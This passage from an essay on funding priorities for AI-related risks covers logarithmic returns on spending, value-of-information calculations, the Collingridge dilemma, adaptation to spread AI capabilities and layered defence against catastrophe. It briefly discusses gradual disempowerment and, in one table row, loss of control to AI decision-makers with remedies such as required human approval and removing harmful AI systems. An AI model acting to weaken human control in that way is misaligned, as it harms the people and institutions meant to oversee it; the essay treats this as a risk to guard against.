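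80,000 Hours' practical advice is much more cautious than its ranking. Its article *Extreme power concentration* gives the problem the highest priority rating, but also says that so few people have tried to address it that it is hard to tell how tractable it is. For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, partly because a badly executed plan could backfire. On gradual disempowerment, the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it says the best interventions are unclear and recommends more research. A fund that followed this advice would make some well-chosen grants to capable people, and wouldn't spend heavily on a problem just because it ranked second.

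### How to divide a budget

People usually take the best opportunities in a field first, so each extra dollar tends to do less good than the one before. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why this often follows a particular pattern when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose that solving it will cost somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion, and that each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of having solved it is then a third after spending $10 million and two thirds after spending $100 million. In general, if the cost lies between x and y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is:

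ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Each doubling of total spending adds the same amount to the chance of success, about 10 percentage points in this example. This pattern is called logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are also roughly logarithmic across a whole field of different problems, if the problems vary enormously in difficulty and their difficulty is unrelated to their benefits. Drug research fits the pattern, because the number of new drugs in the United States has grown steadily while research spending has grown exponentially.

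Logarithmic returns lead to a simple rule for dividing money between two risks. Let a be the benefit of a given percentage increase in spending on the first risk, and b the benefit of the same increase on the second. These are the stakes, and they combine the size of a risk with its tractability. If we spend x on the first risk and y on the second, the total benefit is:

a × ln(x) + b × ln(y)

An extra dollar then adds a ÷ x if spent on the first risk and b ÷ y if spent on the second. Moving money between them stops helping when these amounts are equal, so the best division is in proportion to a and b, and the lower-ranked risk should still get some money. If a is 70 and b is 30, the first risk should get $7 million out of $10 million and the second $3 million. If the fund gave them $9 million and $1 million instead, the next dollar would do almost four times as much good on the second risk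 (30 ÷ 1 compared with 70 ÷ 9).

A fund that is unsure about the stakes can use their average. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 60, the second risk should still get $3 million, even though there is a 50% chance the money will achieve nothing.

The rule, however, applies to all the money spent on the two risks, not just one fund's share. If other funders already spend $90 million on the first risk and $2 million on the second, the best division of the full $102 million gives the second about $31 million. The fund should therefore give its entire $10 million to the second risk, which would still have less than its ideal share. 80,000 Hours calls the ideal division of everyone's resources a "world portfolio" and advises people to look for the problems that are furthest from their ideal share.

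The available estimates suggest that resources are currently divided very unevenly. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only tens on each of many other AI risks. It estimates that philanthropists give $1 billion a year to pandemic prevention, which includes natural pandemics. 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people working on power concentration driven by AI, and fewer who do so full time. Assuming each costs $200,000 a year, together they cost less than $10 million, so the fund could roughly double the field for a year. These estimates come from one organisation and leave out most of the lawyers, officials and academics who work on concentrated power in general.

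The logarithmic rule is least reliable for a field this small. Taken literally, it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, but $1,000 isn't enough to hire a researcher. Cotton-Barratt expects returns at the very start of a field to be higher than the rule predicts, which favours the neglected risk. But to double the field in a year, the fund would have to find dozens of competent people who don't already work on the problem.

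How much good the next grant would do is also a separate question from how much money a problem needs in total. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* compares two people's views of the same risk. One thinks each new worker would be extremely useful, but 100 would finish the job. The other thinks each would do a tenth as much, but the work might need a million people. The first has the better reason to join now, while the second should want society to spend far more. So even if the next grant for social disruption looks unimpressive, governments may eventually need to spend a great deal on the problem.

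Some donors already use an explicit model to divide their money. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has a Cross-Cause Fund that spreads donations across three cause areas. It also offers a quiz that recommends a division based on each donor's moral and factual assumptions. Donors can see how their assumptions affect the recommendation, but the model still depends on an estimate of how much good money can do in each area.

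### What is a study worth?

The fund could try to improve its estimates before dividing the money. The value of information is how much we expect a decision to improve if we learn something first. We can calculate it for the earlier choice between a grant to address a known risk, a grant to address disruption and a split between the two. If severe disruption has a 25% chance, the grant for the known risk is the best choice, with an average loss of 40 units.

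Suppose the fund could find out in advance whether disruption would be severe. If it would be, the fund would support work on disruption and lose 40 units. Otherwise, it would fund the known risk and lose 20. The average loss would be (0.25 × 40) + (0.75 × 20) = 25, so perfect knowledge is worth 15 units.

Real studies are worth less than perfect ones because they can be wrong. In the next table, an 80% accurate study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether disruption will be severe or mild. If the study predicts mild disruption, the fund always chooses the known risk.

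| Accuracy | Chance of severe disruption if the study predicts it | Grant after that prediction | Average loss | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 29% | Known risk | 40 | 0 |
| 60% | 33% | Split | 39.25 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 57% | Disruption | 34 | 6 |
| 100% | 100% | Disruption | 25 | 15 |

If the study with 55% accuracy predicted severe disruption, the probability of severe disruption would rise from 25% to 29%. But the fund would choose the known risk at either probability, so the study is worth nothing to it. The study with 80% accuracy is worth 6 units, about what the fund's grants prevent per million dollars, so it would roughly break even if it cost $1 million.

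The case for the study is much stronger if other funders also use the result. Ten funds of the same size facing the same choice could together gain up to 60 units from the 80% study, which would still cost $1 million. This is a good reason for funders to share the cost of research on poorly understood risks and publish it.

The value of a study depends on how likely it is to change a decision, not just on how little is known. Perfect knowledge would be worth 20 units if severe disruption had a 50% chance, but only 1.2 if it had a 2% chance, because the fund would then almost certainly make the same grant. Similarly, a government that pays the same benefit to everyone who loses a job doesn't need to know whether AI or remote work caused the fall in junior hiring, unless it is also choosing between a tax on automation and a subsidy for training new staff in person.

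The most useful thing to learn about gradual disempowerment may be whether any remedy works. If the fund still had nothing promising to pay for, another estimate of the risk's probability wouldn't change much, but a small trial could give some evidence of how tractable the problem is. 80,000 Hours similarly argues for exploring new problems because, if the first people to try find an area promising, others can follow.

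### The case against waiting

A study takes time, and the grants may become less useful while the fund waits. In the example, perfect knowledge increases the average harm prevented from 60 units to 75. If the delay made every grant a fifth less effective, that average would fall back to 60, the same as without the study.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town could have kept cars out of its centre cheaply in 1910, but few people foresaw the traffic. By 1970 its residents had moved to suburbs reachable only by car.

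AI could produce the same dilemma. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that a major disruption to the labour market could lead to mass dissatisfaction and an unstable society, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. Gradual disempowerment is the extreme case, because the people who would need to reverse it would be losing the power to do so.

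However, early action can also make mistakes hard to reverse. Suppose a government had responded to the fall in junior hiring by taxing firms that use AI, and remote work later turned out to be the main cause. The tax would have done little for young workers, but some firms would be profiting from its exemptions and lobbying to keep it. Early rules may also favor the companies that helped write them.

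Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. This is a better guide than a general rule to act or to wait, because it distinguishes between measures that either rule would treat alike. A fund can easily end a two-year grant to track how employers use AI, but a legislature may never repeal a permanent licensing system. When the effects of waiting could be irreversible and nobody knows a reliable remedy, there is a strong case for measurement and small trials now, and a much weaker one for large permanent schemes.

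### Adapting to AI that already exists

Most work on the dangers of advanced AI focuses on controlling what companies develop and who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become harder as more people can afford to build powerful systems. Training GPT-3, an early language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. The researchers therefore also recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI capabilities that have already spread.

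They describe three ways to do this. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. These are some of their examples:

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Make interference a crime | Label the origin of photos and videos | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |
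| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Detect intruders early | Use AI to find and fix security flaws | Give hospitals backup power |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human approval | Remove harmful AI systems from important roles |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples to illustrate the method and don't claim that each measure would work. The method suits attacks best, because an attack involves a harmful use that someone can prevent. Mass unemployment could result from thousands of firms using AI legally and for ordinary reasons, so society would have to rely more on remedies such as income support.

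"Resilience" can mean a society's capacity to adapt by identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. In this sense, resilience depends on understanding, since officials can't plan a specific response to a harm they haven't identified. Stores of food and spare parts, by contrast, can help even when nobody foresaw the cause of the shortage.

### Three layers of defence

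*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection against extinction into three layers, all of which must fail for extinction to occur. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe.

Suppose prevention fails 10% of the time, response fails in 20% of those cases, and resilience fails in 5% of the cases that remain. The chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Halving any one of the three failure rates halves the total, so a fund should look for the layer whose failure rate is cheapest to halve. That will often be a layer others have neglected, since the easiest improvements are usually made first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three.

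They also discuss conditions that weaken the layers without threatening extinction themselves. Social disruption could be one. If people no longer trusted official warnings, and a failing government couldn't distribute food, the failure rates for response and resilience might both double. The chance of extinction would then rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, even though the original threat was no more likely. These numbers illustrate Kasirzadeh's concern about a cyberattack that strikes an already weakened society, but they are invented, and nobody has measured the real effect.

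The three layers are harder to apply to gradual disempowerment. It has no clear starting point to prevent and no emergency to respond to. Resilience may also fail if the institutions that would organise a recovery are the ones that have changed.

### Which measures help against both kinds of risk?

Resilience can hedge against uncertainty about which risk is worse. Suppose a third applicant offers the fund a resilience project that would lose 60 units if disruption is severe and 30 if it is mild. At a 25% chance of severe disruption, its average loss is 37.5, compared with 40 from funding the known risk. The project also reduces the value of perfect knowledge from 15 units to 12.5, because a well-hedged fund has less to gain from knowing what will happen. But if the project lost 5 units more in each case, its average loss would be 42.5 and the known risk would be the better choice. The case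 for resilience therefore depends on how well the particular measure works, not just on how general it is.

Some measures help with only one kind of risk, and others make one risk better and another worse:

| Measure | Weapons and cyberattacks | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles of masks and vaccines | Help against biological attacks | Little direct help |
| Backup power and offline records | Help against cyberattacks | Little direct help |
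| Income support that starts automatically | Helps when an attack closes workplaces | Helps people who lose their jobs, but may leave them dependent on the state |
| Independent courts and trusted public information | Help people to follow emergency advice and limit the abuse of emergency powers | Help to preserve shared facts and limit concentrated power |
| Mass surveillance | May catch some attackers | Makes it easier to concentrate power |

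Income support and strong institutions look like the best hedges, but they don't stop a pathogen or restart a power station. A government preparing for a biological attack still needs masks, even if it has a general resilience programme.

Research on other catastrophes has found similar conflicts. *No Place to Hide?* reviewed which parts of the world could best withstand disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, and found that nowhere was resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but still depended on trade and international cooperation. Isolation can protect an island from a pandemic but make it harder to import medicine or machine parts.

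The same review found that good government, including more democracy and less inequality, was among the most common sources of resilience. This strengthens the second applicant's case, because a grant that protects a country's courts might also help the country survive an attack that the first applicant failed to prevent. But preventing a biological attack could also protect the courts, because governments often take emergency powers during a pandemic and don't always give them back.
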